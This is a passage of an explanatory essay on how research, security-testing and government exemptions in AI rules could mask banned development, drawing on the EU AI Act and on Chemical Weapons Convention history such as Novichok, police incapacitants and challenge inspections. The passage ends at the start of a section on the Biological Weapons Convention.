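# Exemptions for research, security testing and government use in AI rules, and how they can hide forbidden development

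## What exemptions are for and how they can be misused

An exemption is a provision that permits, under stated conditions, an activity that a rule would otherwise forbid or require a license for. Rules on dangerous technology nearly always contain some. For example, the treaty against chemical weapons lets laboratories make small amounts of the banned agents, and export control laws let scientists publish most of their findings. Exemptions are also common in other areas of law. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) searched US federal statutes and regulations and found roughly one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. For rules on artificial intelligence, the worry is that someone could use an exemption to build what the rules forbid, and the practical problem is working out what reporting or inspection would prevent it.

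Suppose a parliament bans AI systems that can break into computer networks without human direction, but exempts research, security testing and the work of state agencies. A university group may then build such a system to study how automated attacks unfold. A testing firm may test whether a commercial model can attack a dummy network. An intelligence service may build its own such system in secret.

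There are decent reasons for these exemptions. People who design defences against automated attacks need an automated attacker to test them on. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says that the research provisions of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, let universities and security firms build offensive prototypes so that defenders are better prepared, although how those provisions apply in practice remains uncertain. Testers also need permission to provoke dangerous behaviour. Without it, they cannot report whether a model is capable of that behaviour, and the regulator cannot tell which systems the ban covers.

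A total ban would also prevent useful research. The AI Act prohibits systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques, but researchers may study how people respond to subliminal stimuli. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) justify this on the ground that such research can make later systems safer.

The argument for exempting state agencies rests more on secrecy and jurisdiction than on knowledge. In *Recital 24* of the AI Act, lawmakers explain why they left out military and national security systems. In the part on national security, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they note that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states and that such work has its own operational needs and national rules. Governments have also left activities out of treaties because checking them would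 expose too much. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

### Pretext, diversion and breakout

A company that wants to sell the banned system could set up a research division, call the product a study and carry on. The research would be a pretext, meaning an exempt purpose that someone claims but does not really have. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) expect firms to try something similar under the AI Act by labelling commercial work as research and development, since the Act's research provision does not clearly exclude commercial research. As a precedent, they cite Japan, which killed about 330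 whales a year under an exemption for science.

The university group may be honest and still supply the forbidden use. A departing student copies the model, or engineers who worked on it move to a product team and take what they learned with them. Diversion means moving materials, models or knowledge from genuine exempt work to a forbidden use, and it can happen even if nobody lied at the start. Yew and colleagues note that datasets released only for research turn up in commercial products, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because a large organisation has lost track of where its data came from. They also describe a firm that knows its research will probably leak into its products and deliberately avoids checking. That sits somewhere between diversion and pretext, and an outside investigator would struggle to tell which it was.

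In a breakout, the state agency stays within the law for years while it trains staff, gathers computing capacity and refines its system under the exemption. Then it stops following the rule, openly or secretly. Every step before the last is lawful, so an inspector who examined each one as it happened would have nothing to report. The closest parallel in Yew and colleagues is a large firm that uses the research exemption to collect scarce talent and patents, waits until its competitors have gone, then commercialises the work and gives up the exemption. Unlike the agency, the firm ends up accepting regulation, but both would have built a lead under the exemption.

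These failures call for different remedies. To guard against a pretext, an authority has to test the claimed purpose by checking who pays for the work, who receives the results, and whether the staff and equipment suit a study or a product. Preventing diversion depends more on knowing who has had access to a model and where the copies are. The risk of breakout depends on how much capability the exemption lets anyone accumulate and how much time others would have to respond. Daley describes this timing problem for a possible treaty on AI training. If monitors detect a prohibited training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it, the detection comes too late to serve as a warning.

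Covert development means building a restricted capability while hiding it or misdescribing its purpose. Pretext and secret diversion are both ways of doing this, while breakout may be covert or open.

An exemption that is too broad can also do harm without anybody misusing it. Coglianese and colleagues describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships from water-pollution requirements in 1973 because officials did not think the matter was important at the time. Ships then discharged ballast water containing zebra mussels into the Great Lakes for decades.

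### Exemption and exclusion from scope

A drafter can write the hypothetical law in two ways. One version bans the system but includes an exemption that lets a registered laboratory build one for research if it notifies the regulator. The other says that the law does not apply to research. This is an exclusion from scope, a provision that puts an activity wholly outside a law so that none of its duties apply. An honest researcher may notice little difference between the two versions.

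Lawyers have long argued over this distinction, mostly because it affects who has to prove what. Bartels and Paddeu (2020), writing about international law, observe that drafters can in principle reach the same result by either route, but they count the burden of proof among the important practical differences. Typically, whoever relies on an exception has to show that its conditions hold, while an authority that wants to apply a law first has to show that the law covers the activity. Drafters can change this arrangement, and Hage, Waltermann and Arosemena (2020), in *Exceptions in International Law*, list dividing the burden of proof among the reasons treaty parties write exceptions. Viñuales (2016), in *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule*, writes that the choice of technique can also change how a tribunal interprets the provision and how far it defers to the state that invokes it.

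The AI Act contains both types, and both apply to live face recognition. Police may not use it in public places except to look for certain victims or suspects or to prevent a serious threat such as a terrorist attack. According to the European Commission, a police force relying on one of these exceptions needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, or in urgent cases must request it within 24 hours. It must delete the data and results if authorisation is refused, and it must notify two regulators of the use. The Act does not apply to an intelligence service that uses the same technology in the same place for national security purposes, so the Act requires none of these steps from it.

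When a law excludes some work entirely, regulators may hear nothing about that work even if everyone acts in good faith, because the law places duties only on the people it covers. Nobody has to file a report, no authority has the power to ask for one, and the people doing the work don't have to tell the regulator that they are relying on the exclusion. They decide for themselves whether they fall outside the law.

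The European Commission stresses that data protection rules and research ethics still bind scientists whose work the AI Act exempts. The Act applies again once someone puts the resulting system on the market, and it already applies to a town that wants to test face recognition on volunteers at a street carnival. The difficulty is that whoever runs a project is also best placed to notice when it is no longer exempt.

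An exclusion is probably the right choice for much research. It costs a small laboratory nothing, and it keeps officials out of scientific work that endangers no one. It also suits a law that regulates the sale and use of products, since an experiment is not yet a product. It is less suitable when the capability is already dangerous inside the laboratory, as in the hypothetical.

Labels do not reliably show whether a provision is an exemption or an exclusion from scope. The European Commission's public questions and answers call military AI "exempt", while its guidelines treat the same provision as an exclusion. A more reliable test is whether anyone would break the law by staying silent.

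### Six features of an exemption

Two exemptions for "research" can have almost nothing in common. To compare them, readers need to know who may use each exemption, for what purpose and up to what amount, who approves the use, what the user must declare, and who checks. A declaration here is a formal report to an authority of what someone is doing, where, and in what amount. Verification means checks by others that the declaration is true and complete. The table compares the hypothetical law, as its parliament first drafted it, with the EU's rules for testing high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, as the European Commission explains them.

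| Feature | Hypothetical law | EU rules for real-world tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any researcher or tester, any state agency | Developers of high-risk systems |
| For what purpose | "Research", "security testing" and state work, all without definitions | Gathering data and checking that the system meets the Act's requirements |
| Up to what amount | No limit | Six months, which the developer can extend by six more |
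| Who approves | Nobody | The national market regulator; 30 days of silence count as approval |
| What the user declares | Nothing | A testing plan, in advance |
| Who checks | Nobody | The same regulator, which may inspect unannounced |

Seen this way, the hypothetical law's exemptions are effectively exclusions. The EU column also shows why we can't conclude much from a filled-in row alone. If an overworked regulator lets the 30 days pass, the test is approved even though nobody has reviewed it. The "amount" here is a period of time, but elsewhere it may be a weight of chemicals or a quantity of computation.

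Approval can also become less rigorous with repeated use. Coglianese and colleagues show that US agencies face fewer procedural demands and less searching court review when they lift a duty than when they impose one. They cite a finding that only about 1 per cent of medical devices reach the market through the full approval process. Most of the others take alternative routes, including one that Congress and the regulator meant for devices substantially equivalent to existing ones.

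### Purpose and quantity

Most exemptions depend on purpose, which is the hardest feature for an outsider to see. The negotiators of the weapons treaties dealt with this through the general-purpose criterion, which bans things by intended purpose instead of relying on a list alone, and treats types and quantities as evidence of that purpose. In the wording published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

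For example, a waterworks can store chlorine to purify water, but an army that fills shells with chlorine has a chemical weapon. A waterworks that stored fifty times the chlorine it could ever use would need to explain why.

A list would be easier to enforce, but it can cover only what its drafters knew about. Pearson, in *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion*, explains that the negotiators wanted the prohibition to cover future weapons made from chemicals that appear on no list. He adds that international inspectors look mainly at the listed chemicals, which leaves national authorities to apply the criterion to everything else. When he wrote in 2006, their methods for doing so had received rather little attention.

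Intentions are hard to verify because an inspector can't measure them the way they can weigh a drum or read a meter, and has to infer them from plans, budgets and what people say. Often the equipment doesn't show what it is being used for. Daley observes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that a cluster of AI chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes alike. To find out which, a monitor has to look inside, but doing so may also reveal trade secrets or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. The inspected party knows this and limits access, so the monitor remains unsure how the equipment is being used.

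The same tension appears in the debate over what AI rules should measure. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that regulators should judge AI systems by intended use and foreseeable effects, as the law of armed conflict judges weapons, and not by the hardware used to train them. It argues that rules based on hardware will catch harmless systems and miss some that people have turned into weapons. Daley defends monitoring training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for now, because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves traces before the model is finished. He accepts that compute is only a warning sign and that better algorithms will make it less informative.

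*The LLM Mirage* has the stronger case on what the law should forbid, but Daley has the stronger case on what anyone can check. The chemical treaty relies on quantity as a sign of purpose, since a laboratory needs grams and an army needs tonnes. AI weakens that link because one copy of a trained model is enough for either a researcher or a thief. In the hypothetical, the honest testing firm and the company with the sham research division could hold identical files.

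### A gap is not evidence of use

The fact that an exemption would allow some conduct doesn't show that anyone is engaging in it. Yew and colleagues identify conduct that would comply with the letter of the AI Act, defeat its intent and save a firm money, but they say there is so far little documentation of firms behaving this way. Much of their support comes from older cases in other fields. They cite estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance, which gives firms a motive but doesn't show that they have acted on it.

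A gap can also be narrower in practice than the rule alone suggests. US patent law, for example, has a judge-made defence for experimental use. Yew and colleagues report that several defendants tried to use it to protect money-making activities and failed.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that an exemption isn't being misused, particularly when the exemption puts an activity entirely outside the scope of the rules. If nobody has to report the activity, nobody collects the records that would show misuse.

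## Chemical weapons: small amounts for research and a disputed police exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It had 193 member states by December 2025, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a summary from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Few treaties measure their exemptions as closely. The drafters set limits on nerve agent research in grams, kilograms and tonnes, and attached declarations and inspections to most of them. But they covered police use in one short phrase, which governments have argued about for more than twenty years.

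Under the treaty's general-purpose criterion, whether a toxic chemical is allowed depends on what it is for. Article II.9 of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the permitted purposes, beginning with peaceful ones such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine. It also permits work directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing a gas mask or an antidote. Armed forces may use toxic chemicals for military purposes that do not depend on their toxicity, as with some rocket fuels. The last entry is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

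Each of these purposes would be hard to give up. Waterworks need chlorine, soldiers need masks that have been tested against real chemical agents, and most governments want their police to have tear gas. The drafters had to decide how much to allow for each purpose and how to check it.

### Limits on the most dangerous chemicals

The treaty sorts the chemicals that inspectors monitor into three schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, such as sarin and sulphur mustard. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time, for all permitted purposes together, and may acquire no more than that in a year. It must be able to justify even smaller amounts. The permitted purposes are also narrower than in Article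 II.9. They cover research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, but not industry or policing, so a police force can't keep sarin.

Part VI of the annex then divides production into tiers.

| Where | Purposes | Amount per year | Who approves | What the state declares | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per state | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Within the state's one tonne | The state | Design in advance, then past and planned work every year | OPCW inspectors, with instruments on site |
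| One further facility for protective work | Protective only | Up to 10 kg | The state | The same | The same |
| Other research facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg each | The state | The same | The same |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | Nobody, under Part VI | Nothing | Nobody |

At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the vessels above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production line must not be set up for continuous operation. These limits guard against breakout, because a state that decided to leave the treaty would still have to build a full-scale factory before it could supply an army, and other states might notice the construction.

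A state that plans a new facility in any of the top three tiers must send the OPCW a technical description at least 180 days before work begins. It then files two reports a year. One covers what the facility made, used, stored and passed on, and lists the ingredients so that an inspector can compare them with the output. The other covers what the state expects the facility to make the next year and why. OPCW staff track these filings in notes such as *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

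At the 10-kilogram sites, inspectors check that nobody is making an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that the amounts fit the stated need, and that nobody has diverted the product to another use. At the single small-scale facility, Part VI only requires them to confirm that the declared quantities are correct and do not exceed the one-tonne ceiling, which is a little odd because this is the largest site.

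Laboratories in the last tier, which make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine, owe the OPCW no declaration and receive no routine inspections. The case for this is mostly practical. Toxicologists and drug researchers use tiny amounts of some listed substances, and international inspections of every such laboratory would be expensive and turn up very little. States have already had to loosen one rule that got in the way of medicine. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on Schedule 1, and any shipment to another country used to need 30 days' notice. Since 1999, laboratories have been able to send 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes as long as the notice arrives by the time of the transfer.

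Laboratories may not use this last tier for protective work, even to make a single gram. Part VI does not explain why, but the likely reason is that protective work most resembles weapons development. A defence laboratory that tests masks and detectors needs real agent, may need to know how it behaves in the air, and often answers to the same ministry as the army. If such a laboratory could make its own small supply unobserved, it could easily use "protection" as a pretext for weapons work. The present rule limits each country's protective production to two sites, and the OPCW inspects both.

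An army would gain almost nothing from the unwatched tier. Ten thousand laboratories, each making the full 100 grams a year, would together make one tonne, and Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the treaty. But the tier could be enough for a poisoner, because killing one person takes only a small fraction of 100 grams. The OPCW receives no list of these laboratories, so it can't notice a new one. It also can't add their output to the declared amounts to check whether a state has stayed under its one-tonne ceiling.

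The ban still covers these small amounts, which are effectively exempt only from the reporting rules. A chemist who makes any amount of a nerve agent to kill somebody has made a chemical weapon under Article II. National law can fill part of the reporting gap. Britain requires a licence from anyone who makes or keeps Schedule 1 chemicals, and ministers report to Parliament every year on how the law is working, most recently in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

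### Novichok

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists began developing in the early 1970s, mainly at a state institute in Moscow. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the institute whose job included preventing foreign spies from detecting the work, and fellow chemist Lev Fedorov revealed the programme in the newspaper Moscow News in September 1992. The security service arrested Mirzayanov for revealing state secrets, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1994. Negotiators had finished the text of the treaty in the month the article appeared, and its schedules did not include the Novichok agents.

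Governments then did not change the schedules for a quarter of a century, perhaps because they feared that listing the agents publicly would show other states what to make. When Mirzayanov gave more details in a memoir in 2008, the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book, according to a leaked cable. As late as 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on the agents.

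The agents were still illegal, because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose and not on whether it is listed. But Part VI applies only to Schedule 1 chemicals, and Novichok agents were not on the schedule in those years. A Russian laboratory that made one then did not need the 100-gram tier to avoid routine inspection under Part VI. Russia's relevant duties came from Article III, which requires each state to declare any chemical weapons it holds and any laboratory or test site it has used since 1946 primarily to develop them. Russia declared no Novichok stocks or programme. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared.

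Less than six months later, in March 2018, a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died in July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that had contained the agent. An independent inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

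The attack led member states to revise the list. In November 2019 they accepted by consensus two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and one from Russia, which added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 from 7 June 2020. These were the first additions to the schedules. Ten weeks after the change took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in several European countries found a Novichok agent in his samples. The OPCW confirmed the finding and reported that the substance resembled the newly listed agents but was not itself on the list.

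The latest accusation concerns epibatidine, a frog toxin that appears on no schedule. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. In February 2026, five European governments, including Britain, France and Sweden, jointly accused Russia of killing him, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a topic page of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington. Britain said he was "highly likely killed with epibatidine" in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026.

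Russia has always denied involvement in the Skripal and Navalny poisonings, as TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons* notes. In 2020 it asked OPCW inspectors to come and investigate Navalny's case. The visit never took place, and Fernando Arias, who headed the OPCW at the time, blamed Russia for setting stricter conditions than other countries. After the Skripal poisoning in Salisbury, Russian officials also suggested that the agent could have come from a Western laboratory. The Czech president, Miloš Zeman, helped them that spring by saying that a Czech military institute had made a small amount of a related agent for tests, so Russia could use another country's genuine protective work to support an alternative explanation.

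The OPCW's laboratories have confirmed the type of agent in both cases, but nobody has publicly shown where chemists made it. Mark Sedwill, then Britain's national security adviser, wrote to NATO in April 2018 that Russia had produced and stored small quantities of Novichok within the previous decade. Much of the intelligence behind his letter remains secret. In 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat used telephone records to argue that the programme had continued inside institutes with civilian or medical research tasks. If Bellingcat is right, research was a pretext, but no international inspector has publicly tested its claim on site, and it remains an inference.

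Evidence of diversion is firmer for the years before the treaty came into force. A nerve agent killed the Russian banker Ivan Kivelidi and his secretary in 1995. A chemist who had worked in the state programme told investigators that he had sold the poison, according to case files that journalists published in 2018.

The Novichok case shows the weakness of a list more clearly than the weakness of the small-laboratory tier. Since June 2020, a defence institute that makes a listed Novichok agent has had to declare it. A state willing to break Article III can leave the institute out of its declaration, as Britain and the United States say Russia does. The tier would help such a state less, by giving it an excuse if anyone found traces.

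### Policing as a purpose

In October 2002 Chechen gunmen held more than 800 people in a Moscow theatre for three days. Russian forces ended the siege by pumping an anaesthetic gas into the building and then storming it. The gunmen never set off their explosives, but about 130 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the gas and the poor medical care that followed. Russia's health minister said the substance was based on fentanyl, an opioid.

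People on both sides of the argument about police chemicals can cite the siege. An explosion might have killed everyone in the hall, and it is hard to name another tool that could have stopped dozens of armed people at once. But no one could control the dose each person in the crowd received. In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia's decision to use the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, but that Russia had planned the rescue and the medical help badly.

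Article II.9 does not clearly forbid what Russia did. The treaty defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as unscheduled chemicals that cause irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends. States must declare the identity of every chemical they hold for riot control, but not the amount. They don't have to declare even the identity of other chemicals that police might use, such as the anaesthetic in Moscow. Without declared amounts, outsiders can't compare quantity with purpose, as the general-purpose criterion requires.

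States have not been careful with the declarations they have made. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded in 2014 that only 17 of the 59 chemicals states had declared as riot control agents met the treaty's definition, according to the Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021).

The United States has long suspected that some governments develop weapons from medical drugs and describe the work as police equipment or ordinary science. Its main example is Iran. An earlier US compliance report based its concern on Iranian scientific publications about what the Iranians called "incapacitating chemical agents". Shampaine (2025), the US representative to the OPCW, said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine* that Iran had an active chemical weapons programme. She cited leaked documents describing an Iranian military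 university's work on grenades to spread medetomidine, an anaesthetic. She also noted that the United States had sanctioned the Shahid Meisami Group in December 2020. She said the group had tested and produced chemicals for use as incapacitating agents at the request of an Iranian defence research organisation.

Grenades are better evidence than scientific papers, because grenades have no medical use. They don't show whether soldiers or police were meant to use them, though the role of a military university and a defence organisation suggests soldiers. The documents became public through a leak, the accuser is an adversary of Iran, and the OPCW has not ruled on the charge. Iran's representative told the OPCW's Executive Council in October 2026 that his country complied fully. According to *نگرانیها درباره پایبندنبودن آمریکا به کنوانسیون شیمیایی بیپاسخ مانده است* (2026), a report by Iran's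 state broadcaster, IRIB News, he added that Washington had left Iranian questions, including some about American incapacitating agents, unanswered for more than two decades.

Russia makes a similar countercharge. Its 2021 paper cites a study from 2000 in which researchers at Pennsylvania State University assessed sedatives, anaesthetics and other drugs as possible "non-lethal" weapons, and a 2018 American patent for bullets filled with incapacitating substances. Russia acknowledges that the United States has stated since 2013 that it does not develop, produce, stockpile or use incapacitating chemicals. A study or a patent doesn't show that a government has built a weapon, and neither do the Iranian papers on which the United States first based its suspicions. The two sets of research can look alike to outsiders.

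The US government does not always decide whether a country has broken the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the State Department found in 2022 that Russia kept an undeclared chemical weapons programme, while the department reached no conclusion on Chinese research into drug-based agents.

The most serious recent allegation about policing concerns Iran's suppression of protests in January 2026. *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), from the think tank FDD, reports claims by several groups and individuals that the authorities may have used poisonous chemicals on protesters.

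### Whether a vote can narrow the exemption

On 1 December 2021 the OPCW's members voted 85 to 10 to adopt the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Under this decision, spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision covers drugs like the one used in the Moscow theatre, although it does not mention the siege. It does not restrict tear gas or address other permitted purposes such as medicine.

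The proposal had 32 sponsors in March 2021 and 52 by December (OPCW, 2021). They relied on the Scientific Advisory Board, which had explained that a drug that is safe in an operating theatre can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. The cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently, and police need a dose that works fast. The sponsors therefore argued that such drugs are the wrong type of chemical for policing, so the treaty's existing condition on types and quantities already ruled them out.

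Russia objected that the decision neither defined nor listed the chemicals it covered, and that "law enforcement" was also undefined and a matter for each state. It argued that any government could therefore accuse another of a violation, and nobody could apply the rule uniformly. It also argued that police facing terrorists have no substitute for a fast-acting inhaled agent with reversible effects. It proposed that states agree on definitions, list the chemicals covered and amend the treaty.

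The Islamic Republic of Iran (2021) made the more careful legal argument. It said that because Article II.9 permits law enforcement "including" riot control, law enforcement must cover more than riot control, so police may use other toxic chemicals as long as the types and quantities suit that purpose. Iran also argued that some sedatives are safer than tear gas and that the Council had exceeded its powers by proposing what amounted to an amendment. It said it would disassociate itself from the result.

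Iran is right about the word "including". Lawyers often explain the wider phrase by pointing out that some countries execute prisoners by lethal injection. Iran's point about safer sedatives is less convincing, because the board was largely concerned about using clouds of a drug on crowds, and a better drug would not entirely remove that concern. Russia's call for a list would appeal to anyone who must enforce the rule, but Novichok suggests that a determined state would develop chemicals that are not on it.

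The vote was valid as a decision, since the treaty lets the Conference settle matters of substance by a two-thirds majority when it cannot reach consensus. An amendment is much harder to pass because a majority of all members must vote for it, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. With ten governments opposed, the sponsors could not have passed an amendment, which explains why they chose a decision.

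The decision therefore binds Russia and Iran only if it correctly states what they had already accepted in 1997. The International Court of Justice dealt with a comparable question in 2014, in Australia's case against Japan's whaling under a scientific exemption. Australia relied partly on resolutions of the whaling commission, but the court held that those adopted without Japan's support were not an agreement between the parties on what their treaty meant. A tribunal could treat the chemical weapons decision the same way and still conclude, from its own reading of Article II, that a cloud of anaesthetic is not a legitimate police tool.

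For states that accept the decision, spraying an anaesthetic does not count as law enforcement, so making or storing it for that use is not a permitted purpose and Article I forbids it. The members also noted that munitions specifically designed for spraying it would be chemical weapons. Crowley and Dando (2022) responded to the decision in the journal Science, in *Central nervous system weapons dealt a blow*. Russia had cited their earlier research as evidence that several countries had worked on incapacitating weapons.

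A vote can legally narrow a treaty exemption for the states that agree, and make the exemption harder for other states to rely on. Before 2021, a government caught with such a grenade could say it was for the police, and other states would have had to argue about the treaty's wording. Now most of the states that voted have rejected that defence in advance. But the decision created no new declaration or inspection requirements, and hospitals and pharmaceutical laboratories everywhere still hold the drugs involved. Medical or protective purposes would not easily explain a grenade, but a government could still use them as a pretext for having the drugs.

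### What the OPCW has found and failed to find since 2025

The OPCW finished verifying the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023, but states can leave weapons undeclared, as Syria did. Syria joined the organisation in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which the OPCW was thought to have eliminated by 2016, but SIPRI records that later investigations found Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Inspectors got proper access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. In May 2026, with the new authorities' help, they found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria's minister for emergencies told the OPCW conference that his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages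 of documents, which no routine inspection could have produced.

In Ukraine the dispute concerns riot control agents such as tear gas, which Russian police could lawfully use at home but which the treaty forbids armies to use as a method of warfare. The United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* says that OPCW reports documented five instances involving chemicals on the front line, and that the real number is far higher. Britain told the November 2026 conference that a Ukrainian national investigation had attributed such use to Russia, and that the OPCW's staff had confirmed that the investigation's methods were sound. Russia accuses Ukraine of the same conduct and of producing chemical agents.

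The newest US finding of non-compliance is about Sudan, where the army has been fighting a paramilitary force since April 2023. In 2025, the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that in July 2026 American diplomats told the Executive Council that Sudan remained in violation, and demanded a full declaration and unrestricted access for inspectors. They also rejected Sudan's own investigative committee as a substitute, although the United States (2025) had welcomed that committee a year earlier.

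According to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026), The New York Times and The Washington Post reported in September 2026 that Sudan's army had developed a chemical weapons programme, tested bombs in the desert and built a secret stockpile. In October 2025, France 24 traced chlorine from suspected attacks north of Khartoum to a shipment that the supplier said was for treating drinking water. If that is correct, the chlorine was clearly diverted from one of the peaceful purposes in Article II.9.

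Sudan denies the charge. *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays* (2026), from the state news agency SUNA, cites a remark by the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, as support for the denial. She told the conference in November that nobody had yet given her staff detailed information about the allegations. The National quotes the same remark as a complaint, reporting that she called the lack of information disappointing and urged governments to share what they had, confidentially if necessary. Her remark does not clear Sudan, but it does mean that the OPCW has not been able to examine the evidence behind the American finding.

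A lack of money may soon limit what the inspectors can do. Most of the US contribution for 2026, about €17 million, was still unpaid in November, and Dallafior has warned that she may have to suspend some monitoring in 2027, according to Shorouk News' *طهران تتهم واشنطن بعرقلة عمل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية*. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

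### The inspection nobody has used

The drafters expected some states to lie in their declarations, so Article IX lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, including a laboratory in the 100-gram tier. The accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, 31 of the 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

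The rules then set short deadlines. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108 hours. They may stay for 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend the inspection. While the two sides settle the exact boundary, the inspectors can secure the site and monitor vehicles that leave it.

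Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, a set of rules that lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may ask inspectors to test only for the presence of listed chemicals, or let them choose a sample of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern by other means. Without these limits, governments with secret military sites of their own and companies with trade secrets would probably not have accepted inspectors' right to go anywhere.

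*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory", and there is still no public sign that any state has made one. In the disputes of 2025 and 2026, governments chose gentler methods. Members put questions to Russia and Sudan under the clarification rules in Article IX. Russia asked for a technical assistance visit to investigate its claims against Ukraine and was still negotiating the terms six months later, according to *Russia Negotiating OPCW Expert Visit to Donbass for 6 Months* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. As far as press reports show, even the American demand for immediate inspections in Sudan was a diplomatic statement, not a formal challenge.

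This probably has several causes. A government that makes a challenge has to state its grounds, which may expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, even if it moved the evidence beforehand. The accused state may also respond with a challenge of its own, and the United States, Russia and Iran all have military laboratories that they would rather not open to each other. After decades without a challenge, the first one would now look like a grave escalation, although the drafters meant challenges to be an ordinary right.

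States could reduce some of these drawbacks by using the procedure regularly or by making a request together. But up to five days could still pass between the first notice and inspectors entering the buildings. Nobody could dismantle a factory or clean up a bombing range in that time without leaving traces, but a laboratory that had made only a few grams might have little left to find.

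## Biological weapons: defensive research without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention has outlawed germ weapons since 1975 and has 189 member states. Article I forbids them to develop, make, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the type and the amount. Prophylactic work prevents disease, for instance with a vaccine, and protective work includes developing masks and detectors. The article's second paragraph bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

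Article I relies on the general-purpose criterion, as the chemical treaty later did. But the biological treaty sets no quantity limits, requires no declarations and has no inspectors. A defence ministry may keep any amount of anthrax that it can justify, and in practice it only has to convince its own lawyers. The treaty bans development but doesn't mention research, and governments have never agreed on where research stops and development begins.

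The treaty left so much open because doctors and vets have to study diseases like anthrax and plague, which people and animals catch naturally, and vaccine makers have to grow dangerous microbes in bulk. A limit in grams would also be less useful than it is for nerve agents, because a living sample can multiply. The lack of inspectors had more to do with politics. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them partly because they doubted that germs were much use in war.

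A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

### Biopreparat

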